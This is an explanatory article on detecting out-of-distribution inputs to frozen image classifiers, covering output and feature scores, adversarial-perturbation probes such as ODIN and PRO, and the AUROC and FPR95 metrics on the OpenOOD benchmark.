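# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with adversarial perturbations on frozen classifiers

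## Novel inputs, frozen classifiers and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. One family of detectors leaves the classifier unchanged, alters the input slightly in a deliberately computed way, and measures how the classifier's output changes. The alteration to the input is called an adversarial perturbation, which researchers first studied as a way to fool classifiers.

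### A digit classifier shown a photograph

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then tested it on black-and-white versions of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. The network classified every photograph as a digit, with an average probability of 87%. The average was 91% for random noise and 86% for real digits that the network misread, so a probability in the high eighties could come from either a misread digit or a photograph.

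The cause lies in the last step of the computation. For each class $k$ the network produces a raw score, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the $C$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities always add up to one, and a digit classifier has no eleventh output for "none of these". If all ten logits were equal, each digit would get 10%, which would be easy to spot. But the exponential magnifies small differences, so a lead of 3 in the logits makes a class about twenty times as probable as the runner-up. Training on digits never penalised such a lead on a photograph.

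Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a random digit had a higher top probability than a random photograph 95% of the time. This top probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is a poor measure of confidence on its own but a decent way to rank inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls MSP a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

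### Near and far

An in-distribution input is of the same kind as the training data. An OOD input comes from a different source, usually one whose objects belong to none of the known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, formally defines a second distribution as OOD if some region contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. Its example is a car shown to an animal classifier. It counts a blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer. The formal definition does not clearly imply this, because if the training set has no blurred photographs, blurred dogs also lie where there is almost no training data. In practice, then, whether an input counts as OOD depends on its label.

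Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a small colour photograph of an apple is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) describe near-OOD data as a change in meaning and far-OOD data as a change in both meaning and visual domain. Far-OOD inputs are typically easier to detect.

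### Why keep the network frozen

A developer could add OOD examples to the training set and teach the network to reject them. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object that the possible examples are endless, so retraining takes a lot of computation, and that a network might have to be exceedingly large to both classify familiar inputs and reject OOD ones well. The alternative is a post-hoc detector, which works with a frozen classifier, a trained network whose weights the detector does not change. Post-hoc detectors suit models that somebody else trained, and once the detector accepts an image, the network classifies the original image as before.

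Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, add a commercial reason. Companies often deploy networks as black boxes and keep the training data confidential, which favours detectors that need only the network's output. Perturbation-based detectors only partly meet this requirement, because finding the right direction to change an input normally takes gradients, and therefore access to the weights, even if nobody alters them.

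Freezing the classifier can make detection worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the best method that trained on auxiliary outliers beat every post-hoc score on near-OOD images.

### Scores from the output

A post-hoc detector reduces each input to one number and compares it with a threshold. Usually a higher number means a more familiar input. MSP is simply $\max_k p_k$. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

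$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, often set to 1. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector uses $-E$ as its score, which is higher for these inputs.

A classifier with three classes might output the logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5.

- MSP is 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.936.
- The margin is 5 − 2 = 3.
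- The energy is −log 158.5, or −5.07.

Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 1, −2 and −3. This leaves MSP and the margin unchanged but raises the energy to −1.07, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues show algebraically that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two terms shift MSP in opposite directions. Their example is a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number, which had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

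The overall level of the logits can also mislead. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits than others, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. To correct for this, it subtracts the average in-distribution logits before computing the energy.

Liu, Lochman and Zach went the other way and tried to get more out of the probabilities alone. Their generalized entropy score (GEN) sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, keeps the top $M$, and computes

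$$\mathrm{GEN}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_{(m)}\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

A perfectly certain prediction scores 0, and any less certain prediction scores below 0. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and all three classes kept, the example above scores −0.585, before and after the subtraction. A small $\gamma$ makes the function steep near 0 and 1, so a drop from 99.9% to 99% changes the score noticeably. It also magnifies random variation among very small probabilities. With a thousand classes, those probabilities would dominate the sum, so the sum includes only $M$ classes. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) omits the minus sign from the formula, which, taken literally, ranks inputs backwards.

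### Scores from the features

Other scores use features, the activations of an inner layer, usually the one just before the logits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the Mahalanobis score from the average feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the negative distance from the input's features to the closest class average, with deviations counting for more in directions where training features vary little. This method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Mahalanobis++, a later variant that *MahaVar* (2026) builds on, first rescales every feature vector to the same length so that the features fit this assumption better.

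Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of the bell-shape assumption on their network's features and rejected it. Their KNN score doesn't need this assumption. It is the distance from the input's rescaled feature vector to the $k$-th nearest training vector (the 50th, for CIFAR-10), and a large distance marks the input as novel.

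*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which training features mostly vary, measures the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them, and rescales that length into the logit of an extra, imaginary class for unknown inputs. The score is the softmax probability of this class, so here a higher score means a more novel input. It ranks inputs exactly as the rescaled length plus the energy would.

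### Perturbations computed by the defender

All these scores use the unmodified input. A perturbation-based detector first changes the input, using the input gradient. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, would change if each weight changed slightly. The same procedure can compute the input gradient, which is how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed.

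Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

Each pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$, the maximum change allowed, in whichever direction increases the loss for the label $y$. In a well-known demonstration, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store, changed a network's classification of an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

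Such a small change works because its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with weights of average size 0.1, a step of 0.007 shifts the output by about 2.2. A reduction of that size would remove most of the lead of 3 in the worked example. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the direction has to come from the gradient.

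Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step moves any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

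In tests on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, PGD runs started from 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit. The runs on any one image ended at very similar losses but found perturbations that were far apart. This is mildly encouraging for a detector, because the strength of the response looks like a fairly stable property of the image even when the perturbation is not. The tests covered only in-distribution images.

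Both formulas are untargeted, meaning that they push the input away from its label without specifying which class should replace it. A targeted perturbation moves the prediction towards one chosen class $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the one-step version, which replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus to reduce the loss for the target.

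An attacker perturbs an image before submitting it, whereas in perturbation-based detection the defender perturbs the image after receiving it. The detector computes a perturbation, applies it to a copy of the image, runs the copy through the frozen network, and turns the response into a score. A perturbation used this way is a probe. Because the defender does not know the true label, it has to use the predicted class or try chosen targets in turn. The defender's aim may also be the opposite of an attacker's, as in ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, which changes the input to raise the network's confidence. Since the copy does not need to deceive a human, the defender can tune the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ without keeping the change invisible.

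### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives six in-distribution inputs the scores 11, 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four OOD inputs the scores 7, 5, 3 and 2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. The six in-distribution inputs and four OOD inputs form 24 pairs. The OOD input with score 7 scores below four of the in-distribution inputs, the one with score 5 scores below five, and the other two score below all six. So 21 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

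FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With only six in-distribution inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, which makes the threshold 4. It also accepts the OOD inputs with scores 7 and 5, so FPR95 is 50%.

If the lowest-scoring in-distribution input had scored 5.5 instead of 4, AUROC would have risen only to 91.7%, but FPR95 would have halved to 25%, because FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution inputs with the lowest scores. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. When Liu, Owens and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographed house numbers, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (35.6% against 48.5%) but a slightly worse AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%).

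Neither figure reflects how rare novel inputs are. Among 1,000 inputs of which 10 are novel, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% catches 5 of the 10 and rejects about 50 familiar ones, so roughly 10 out of 11 alarms are false.

Papers use the name FPR@95 for two different measures. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the original toy list, that figure is 2 out of 6, or 33%, instead of 50%. AUROC is the same either way.

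### The OpenOOD benchmark

Early papers chose their own test data, which made results hard to compare. OpenOOD fixes the data and the networks, and version 1.5 covers some 40 methods, including ones that retrain the network. It pairs each in-distribution dataset with near-OOD and far-OOD sets:

| In-distribution | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
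| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 holds small photographs in 100 classes, SVHN holds house numbers, and Places365 holds scenes. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes of larger photographs, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that needs less computing power. SSB-hard takes its images from 980 other categories of the wider ImageNet collection, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The standard network for post-hoc methods in the first three rows is a ResNet-18, with results averaged over three training runs. For ImageNet-1K, it is a ready-made ResNet-50.

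Zhang and colleagues cleaned the test data by removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two older test sets of resized images, because visible artefacts made those images trivial to detect. Liang and colleagues had included resized versions of the same two collections in their tests of ODIN.

They also changed how detectors are tuned, which matters for any method with an $\varepsilon$ to choose. Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but Lee and colleagues object that a developer often has no such examples in advance. OpenOOD supplies OOD tuning images from categories that do not appear in the test.

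For CIFAR, the benchmark divides OOD sets into near and far by content, counting objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The greater difficulty of detecting near-OOD inputs is therefore an empirical finding on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it partly follows from how the sets were sorted.

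## Perturbations that raise or lower the classifier's confidence

The simplest probe changes an image to raise or lower the classifier's confidence, then scores the changed copy. ODIN (Liang et al., 2017) raises confidence, on the premise that it rises more for familiar images than for novel ones. PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection; Chen et al., 2025) instead lowers confidence, which is expected to fall more for novel images. A third detector, AdaSCALE, alters a small share of the pixel values and measures how far the network's strongest features shift.

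### ODIN: one step up

ODIN first divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Training uses $T = 1$. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000, and 1000 usually worked best. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top probability falls from 0.936 at $T = 1$ to 0.334 at $T = 1000$. At that temperature, every image in a three-class problem scores only slightly above one third. These scores are no longer meaningful as probabilities, but they still work for detection, which depends only on how the images rank.

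A high temperature changes the ranking. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $T$ is large, then

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{C - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\bigl(z_{\hat y} - z_j\bigr)}$$

so the score depends on the average lead of the top logit over the others. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 the average lead is 3.5. It is also 3.5 with logits of 5, 4.5 and −1.5, so the two images get practically the same score at $T = 1000$, although their MSPs are 0.936 and 0.622. This helps when familiar classes resemble each other. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog for which the "cat" logit comes close to the "dog" logit, while "car" and "truck" lag far behind. MSP marks the photograph down because of the cat. The average lead mostly ignores the cat and gives credit for the car and the truck. Raising the temperature beyond about 100 makes little further difference, and Liang and colleagues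 prove that the detection error converges to a constant as $T$ grows.

Next comes the perturbation, a single signed gradient step that raises the log of the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr)$$

This is FGSM with the sign of the perturbation reversed and the predicted class in place of the true label. The detector then runs $\tilde{x}$ through the network and accepts the image as in-distribution if the top probability exceeds a threshold. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

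Raising everyone's confidence would achieve nothing if all images gained equally. The argument that they don't starts from a first-order approximation. A small change to the image changes the log score by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change. ODIN moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient, so every term in the sum is positive:

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) \bigr\rVert_1$$

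The 1-norm, $\|\cdot\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A step raises an image's score more when this norm is larger. Suppose two images have equal scores at $T = 1000$ and gradient norms of 0.3 and 0.1. A step of 0.0014 then raises their log scores by 0.00042 and 0.00014. The two scores now differ, and although the difference is tiny, so are the differences between the scores of any two images at this temperature.

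The algebra does not determine which kind of image has the steeper score, so Liang and colleagues measured this on a DenseNet, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the OOD sets, even among images with the same score. ODIN therefore relies on an observation about particular networks and datasets. The step must also be small, because with a large $\varepsilon$ the terms neglected in the approximation matter and detection gets worse.

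The temperature and the step work together in a way that the gradient formula makes clear:

$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} S_j\,\bigl(\nabla_x z_{\hat y} - \nabla_x z_j\bigr)$$

At $T = 1$, if an image's top probability is 99.9%, all the other classes share a total weight of 0.001, so the gradient almost vanishes. Perturbing the most confident images, many of them familiar, would then barely raise their scores. At $T = 1000$, every class has a weight of about $1/C$, and a confident image's score can change as steeply as any other's. In the experiments, combining temperature scaling with perturbation worked better overall than using either alone.

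On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3% for random crops of Tiny ImageNet. It helped much less when the OOD images were closer to the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2%. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the OOD set, it fell from 81.8% to 81.4%. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD images. The DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1% in that test, and the tuned settings were a temperature of 1 and a step of 0.0002, which make ODIN nearly identical to MSP.

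### Choosing the size of the step

Liang and colleagues searched 21 values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.004 and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on held-out images from each OOD test set. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best $\varepsilon$ on random crops from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, was 0, so the whole improvement came from the temperature. These crops are an exception to their remark that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. When they tuned the detector for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on the crops and tested it on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, FPR95 was 14.9%, compared with 7.5% for any of the other tuning sets.

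Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the OOD images from the search. They fix $T$ at 1000 and choose the step that gives in-distribution validation images the highest total score after the perturbation:

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{val}}} S(\hat{x}_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\hat{x}_\varepsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\varepsilon$. The total has a peak because the gradient at the original image is accurate only nearby, so a step that is too long overshoots and the score drops again. Hsu and colleagues try six values from 0.0025 to 0.08, each about twice the one before. This coarse grid can miss the peak, so they suggest halving the result if it overshoots. The procedure needs no class labels and yields one $\varepsilon$ for all OOD sets, whereas the original yielded one per set. They report that it improved or maintained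 detection with several scores, including MSP, ODIN's score and the Mahalanobis score. They note that the Mahalanobis score had used the same kind of step from the start.

However, detection depends on the difference between how much confidence familiar and novel images gain, and the formula uses only the familiar ones. It would give the top score even to a step that raises confidence equally for both. Hsu and colleagues rely on Liang and colleagues' observation that familiar images gain more, so their rule should work where that observation holds, but it gives no indication of where the observation fails.

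The other half of *Generalized ODIN* trains a classifier whose logits are quotients $h_k(x)/g(x)$, so it is not post-hoc. It does this in the hope that $g$ will behave like the probability that the image is in-distribution. The motivating example is a novel image for which the joint probability of "class $k$ and in-distribution" is 0.09 and the probability of "in-distribution" is 0.1. An ordinary classifier outputs the ratio, 0.9.

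ODIN's step is still in use. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with training sets in which some classes have up to a hundred times as many images as others. Peng and colleagues train a network with artificial outliers generated in feature space, then apply ODIN's step at test time and compute the energy of the perturbed copy. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, their network had an average AUROC of 70.3% with plain energy and 77.1% with the ODIN step. A network trained without their additions had 71.5% with or without the step. They attribute the gain to a training term that pushes the energies of familiar features and artificial outliers apart, which they think amplifies the effect of the perturbation. If so, the step helps when the network has been trained for it, which is of little use to someone who can't retrain the classifier.

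### PRO: several steps down

Chen and colleagues define an adversarial version of any score $g$ for which higher means more familiar:

$$g^{*}(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(x + \delta)$$

In words, it is the lowest score that any image within $\varepsilon$ of the original can get, where no single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Finding the true minimum over thousands of pixel values is impractical, so PRO approximates it:

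1. Record the score of the original image, $g(x_0)$.
2. Take a signed step downhill, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x g(x_t)\bigr)$, and record the new score.
3. Repeat until there have been $K$ steps, and return the lowest score on record.

With $K$ steps, the detector needs $K$ backward passes and $K + 1$ forward passes for each image. Chen and colleagues cap $K$ at 7 to limit computation. They apply PRO to MSP, temperature-scaled MSP, entropy and the generalized entropy score GEN.

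A two-class classifier shows the effect. Its MSP is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so a familiar and a novel image that each have a margin of 2.2 both have an MSP of 0.900. If the margin changes linearly with the pixels, with a gradient norm of 200 for the familiar image and 900 for the novel one, a step of 0.001 shifts their margins by 0.2 and 0.9, respectively.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | PRO score |
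|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: margin | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | |
| Familiar: MSP | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Novel: margin | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5, other class | |
| Novel: MSP | 0.900 | 0.786 | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.599 |

MSP does not separate the two images, but any threshold between 0.60 and 0.83 on the PRO score does. The novel image crosses the decision boundary in its third step, so the other class becomes the most probable and confidence rises again. This is why PRO keeps the minimum instead of the final value. Chen and colleagues saw this in practice when many OOD scores rose after a large step, even though the step was in the direction that should lower them.

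The example also shows a mismatch between the definition and the algorithm. The definition allows a total change of $\varepsilon$, but the algorithm takes up to $K$ steps of $\varepsilon$ each and never projects the image back, so a pixel value can drift by $K\varepsilon$. One of the paper's captions nevertheless describes the procedure as projected gradient descent. Under the definition, each image in the example could move only as far as its first step takes it, so the scores would be 0.881 and 0.786, and the gap would shrink from 0.23 to 0.10. Chen and colleagues' sample setting for MSP on CIFAR-100 is five steps of 0.001, or up to 0.005 in total. The mismatch does not harm the detector, since $K$ and $\varepsilon$ are both chosen on a validation set, but a guarantee for changes of size $\varepsilon$ does not cover the changes PRO makes to the image.

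### Why ODIN can harm near-OOD detection

Applying one ODIN step at $T = 1$ to the same two images raises the familiar image's margin to 2.4 and the novel image's to 3.1. Their MSPs become 0.917 and 0.957, so the novel image now scores higher than the familiar one. To first order, a step down lowers an image's log confidence by as much as a step up of the same size would raise it. ODIN's step therefore helps only if the score is steeper for familiar images, and PRO's only if it is steeper for novel ones, so they can't both help on the same network with the same score.

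Chen and colleagues tested ODIN on the OpenOOD platform. Their FPR95 presumably follows OpenOOD's reversed definition. On the default CIFAR-10 network, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 was 53.1% for MSP and 77.0% for ODIN, and AUROC was 87.2% for MSP and 82.2% for ODIN. ODIN raised FPR95 even more on house numbers, a far-OOD set, from 25.8% to 68.6%. For this network, ODIN improved AUROC only on handwritten digits. On the larger datasets, the results differ more clearly between near-OOD and far-OOD images. On ImageNet, ODIN raised FPR95 from 65.7% to 72.5% for near-OOD images and lowered it from 51.5% to 44.0% for far-OOD images.

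Chen and colleagues attribute this to the upper limit on confidence. A familiar image with a probability of 99.9% can gain at most 0.1 percentage points, while a near-OOD image at 80% can gain up to 20. Near-OOD images share enough features with the known classes that a small perturbation can make them look like good examples of one. The step therefore adds false confidence to near-OOD images and closes the confidence gap between them and familiar images.

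This is convincing for $T = 1$. At the temperature of 1000 that Liang and colleagues preferred, no image comes near the ceiling, so something else must contribute. The switch from probabilities to raw logit differences is a likely cause. Energy, which also uses the overall level of the logits, involves no perturbation, yet its FPR95 on the same CIFAR-100 images was 66.6%, well above MSP's 53.1%. Perhaps half of ODIN's deterioration on that pair comes from this change of score and the rest from the perturbation step. On ImageNet, the largest logit alone had a near-OOD FPR95 of 67.8%, between MSP's 65.7% and ODIN's 72.5%, which again suggests that the step itself does some harm.

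### PRO's argument for robust networks

Chen and colleagues argue that PRO should work especially well on networks that have had adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on perturbed images and minimises the worst loss that a small perturbation can cause. Suppose that training has brought the average worst-case loss on in-distribution images below some number $\mathcal{E}$:

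$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Bigr] < \mathcal{E}$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the true class $y$. If the predicted class is the true one, $p_y$ equals the MSP. Changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average) gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Bigr] > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

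So the perturbed MSP of familiar images has a floor, on average. A similar derivation gives a floor for the entropy score.

The bound for MSP doesn't require the assumption that the predicted class is the true one. It holds even when the network misclassifies an image or a perturbation changes the prediction, because the largest probability, $p_{\max}$, is never smaller than the probability of the true class, $p_y$. Any lower bound on $p_y$ is therefore also a lower bound on $p_{\max}$, though a looser one on misclassified images.

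The bound has two more important limits. First, it weakens as $\mathcal{E}$ grows, from a guaranteed average MSP of 61% at $\mathcal{E} = 0.5$ to only 22% at $\mathcal{E} = 1.5$. A ten-class network always has an MSP of at least 10%, so the bound adds no information once $\mathcal{E}$ exceeds 2.3. Second, an average hides the images that cause false alarms. If nine in ten familiar images keep an MSP of 99% and the tenth drops to 20%, the average is still 91%.

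The bound covers only in-distribution images. To separate them from OOD images, the scores of OOD images must fall further. Chen and colleagues argue plausibly, but without proof, that they do, because training never rewarded the network for being stable on such images. In their measurements, a one-step perturbation shifted the MSP of OOD images more than that of CIFAR-10 images. The same difference appeared on a network without robust training, so PRO does not depend on robust training.

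The experiments do not really test the hypothesis about adversarial training either. Chen and colleagues describe their main robust network, LRR, as adversarially trained. But they took it from RobustBench, which ranks networks both by resistance to attacks and by resistance to common corruptions such as noise and blur, and they say they mainly used the top networks for common corruptions. They credit LRR, short for learning rate rewinding, with leading accuracy under common corruption, and the work they cite for it is about compressing networks. Another network gets its robustness from AugMix, a data augmentation method that randomly alters training images. On ImageNet too, one of the two networks they call adversarially robust comes from work on common corruptions, and the other comes from work on making networks rely more on shape than on texture. Resistance to blur does not imply a low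 worst-case loss under a deliberately chosen perturbation, so these networks may not meet the bound's condition.

### What PRO adds to its base scores

Comparing each PRO score with the same score on the unmodified image is a fair way to measure the perturbation's effect. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent. The CIFAR rows are averages over all six OOD sets. The two networks with "Deck" in their names are ensembles.

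| Network | MSP | PRO with MSP | GEN | PRO with GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, default | 37.2 / 89.8 | 31.4 / 90.1 | 41.0 / 90.3 | 29.6 / 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LRR | 32.9 / 91.6 | 26.4 / 91.6 | 42.9 / 92.1 | 19.8 / 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 25.2 / 92.3 | 25.1 / 92.3 | 24.2 / 93.2 | 23.9 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.4 / 93.5 | 23.1 / 93.7 | 21.4 / 93.7 | 23.9 / 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.2 / 92.2 | 29.1 / 91.8 | 25.2 / 92.6 | 27.2 / 92.7 |
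| CIFAR-100, default | 57.4 / 78.6 | 57.7 / 79.1 | 56.0 / 80.2 | 55.7 / 80.3 |
| ImageNet, default, near-OOD | 65.7 / 76.0 | 65.0 / 76.9 | 65.3 / 76.9 | 65.1 / 76.6 |
| ImageNet, default, far-OOD | 51.5 / 85.2 | 52.9 / 85.5 | 35.6 / 89.8 | 37.2 / 89.3 |

On the default CIFAR-10 network, PRO improves detection mostly on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it cut MSP's FPR95 from 53.1% to 38.2%, but with handwritten digits it raised FPR95 from 23.6% to 28.7%.

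With MSP, AUROC barely moved, although FPR95 fell by almost six points. This makes sense under OpenOOD's definition of FPR95, which sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. That threshold depends on the OOD images the classifier misjudges most confidently. PRO is good at lowering the confidence on those images, but it changes the ranking of the rest little.

The paper's most impressive numbers are for the LRR network, but the other three robust CIFAR-10 networks don't show the same benefit. PRO left MSP's FPR95 practically unchanged on one of them and raised it on the other two, and these figures appear only in the appendix. Chen and colleagues had one copy of the LRR network, compared with three training runs of the default one. Their headline claim is that PRO reduces near-OOD FPR95 by more than ten points compared with earlier methods. That claim concerns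 a robust CIFAR-10 network, and there is little evidence that robust training in general makes PRO better.

On CIFAR-100, PRO's average gain is close to zero, but individual datasets show large gains and losses. PRO cut MSP's FPR95 from 59.1% to 48.3% on house numbers and raised it from 57.2% to 62.4% on handwritten digits. With the default ImageNet network, PRO produces small gains on near-OOD images and small losses on far-OOD ones. The gains were larger on an ImageNet network trained with PixMix, another augmentation method, where PRO with entropy lowered FPR95 from 64.7% to 61.7% on near-OOD images and from 46.2% to 41.8% on far-OOD images.

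Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the perturbation's effect on familiar images. They tested a perturbation of size 0.001 on networks for all three datasets. The MSPs of CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, while those of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images fell noticeably more. When the perturbation also lowers the classifier's confidence on familiar images, it separates them less well from out-of-distribution images. They attribute the difference between datasets to the number of classes.

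The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fits this, since their images are the same size. A standard ImageNet input, by contrast, has about 150,000 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, and the effect of a signed step adds up over all of them. Classifiers also make more errors on the larger datasets. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet misclassified 4.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of CIFAR-100 test images, so many familiar CIFAR-100 images are probably close to a decision boundary before they are perturbed.

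PRO is also sensitive to its settings. The sample values in the paper range from a single step of 0.00001 to five steps of 0.001, depending on the dataset and the base score. The best values also vary between networks trained on the same data. In tests on CIFAR-10, small steps were safer because with them detection improved steadily as $K$ grew.

### AdaSCALE: measuring the shift in the features

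ODIN and PRO both read the result of the perturbation from the output. Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, reads it from the features and uses it to adjust a different detector. AdaSCALE builds on SCALE and similar methods, which multiply the features or logits by a factor before computing the energy. The factor is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p(a)} a_j}$$

where $a_j$ are the features and $P_p(a)$ is their $p$-th percentile. It is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the strongest ones. With four features of 10, 5, 3 and 2, $r$ is 20/10 = 2 if only the strongest counts and 20/15 = 1.33 if the top two count. A higher percentile therefore gives a larger factor. One variant multiplies the logits by $r^2$. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 then have a negative energy of 20.0 with the larger factor and 8.9 with the smaller one, so the choice of percentile can matter as much as the logits themselves.

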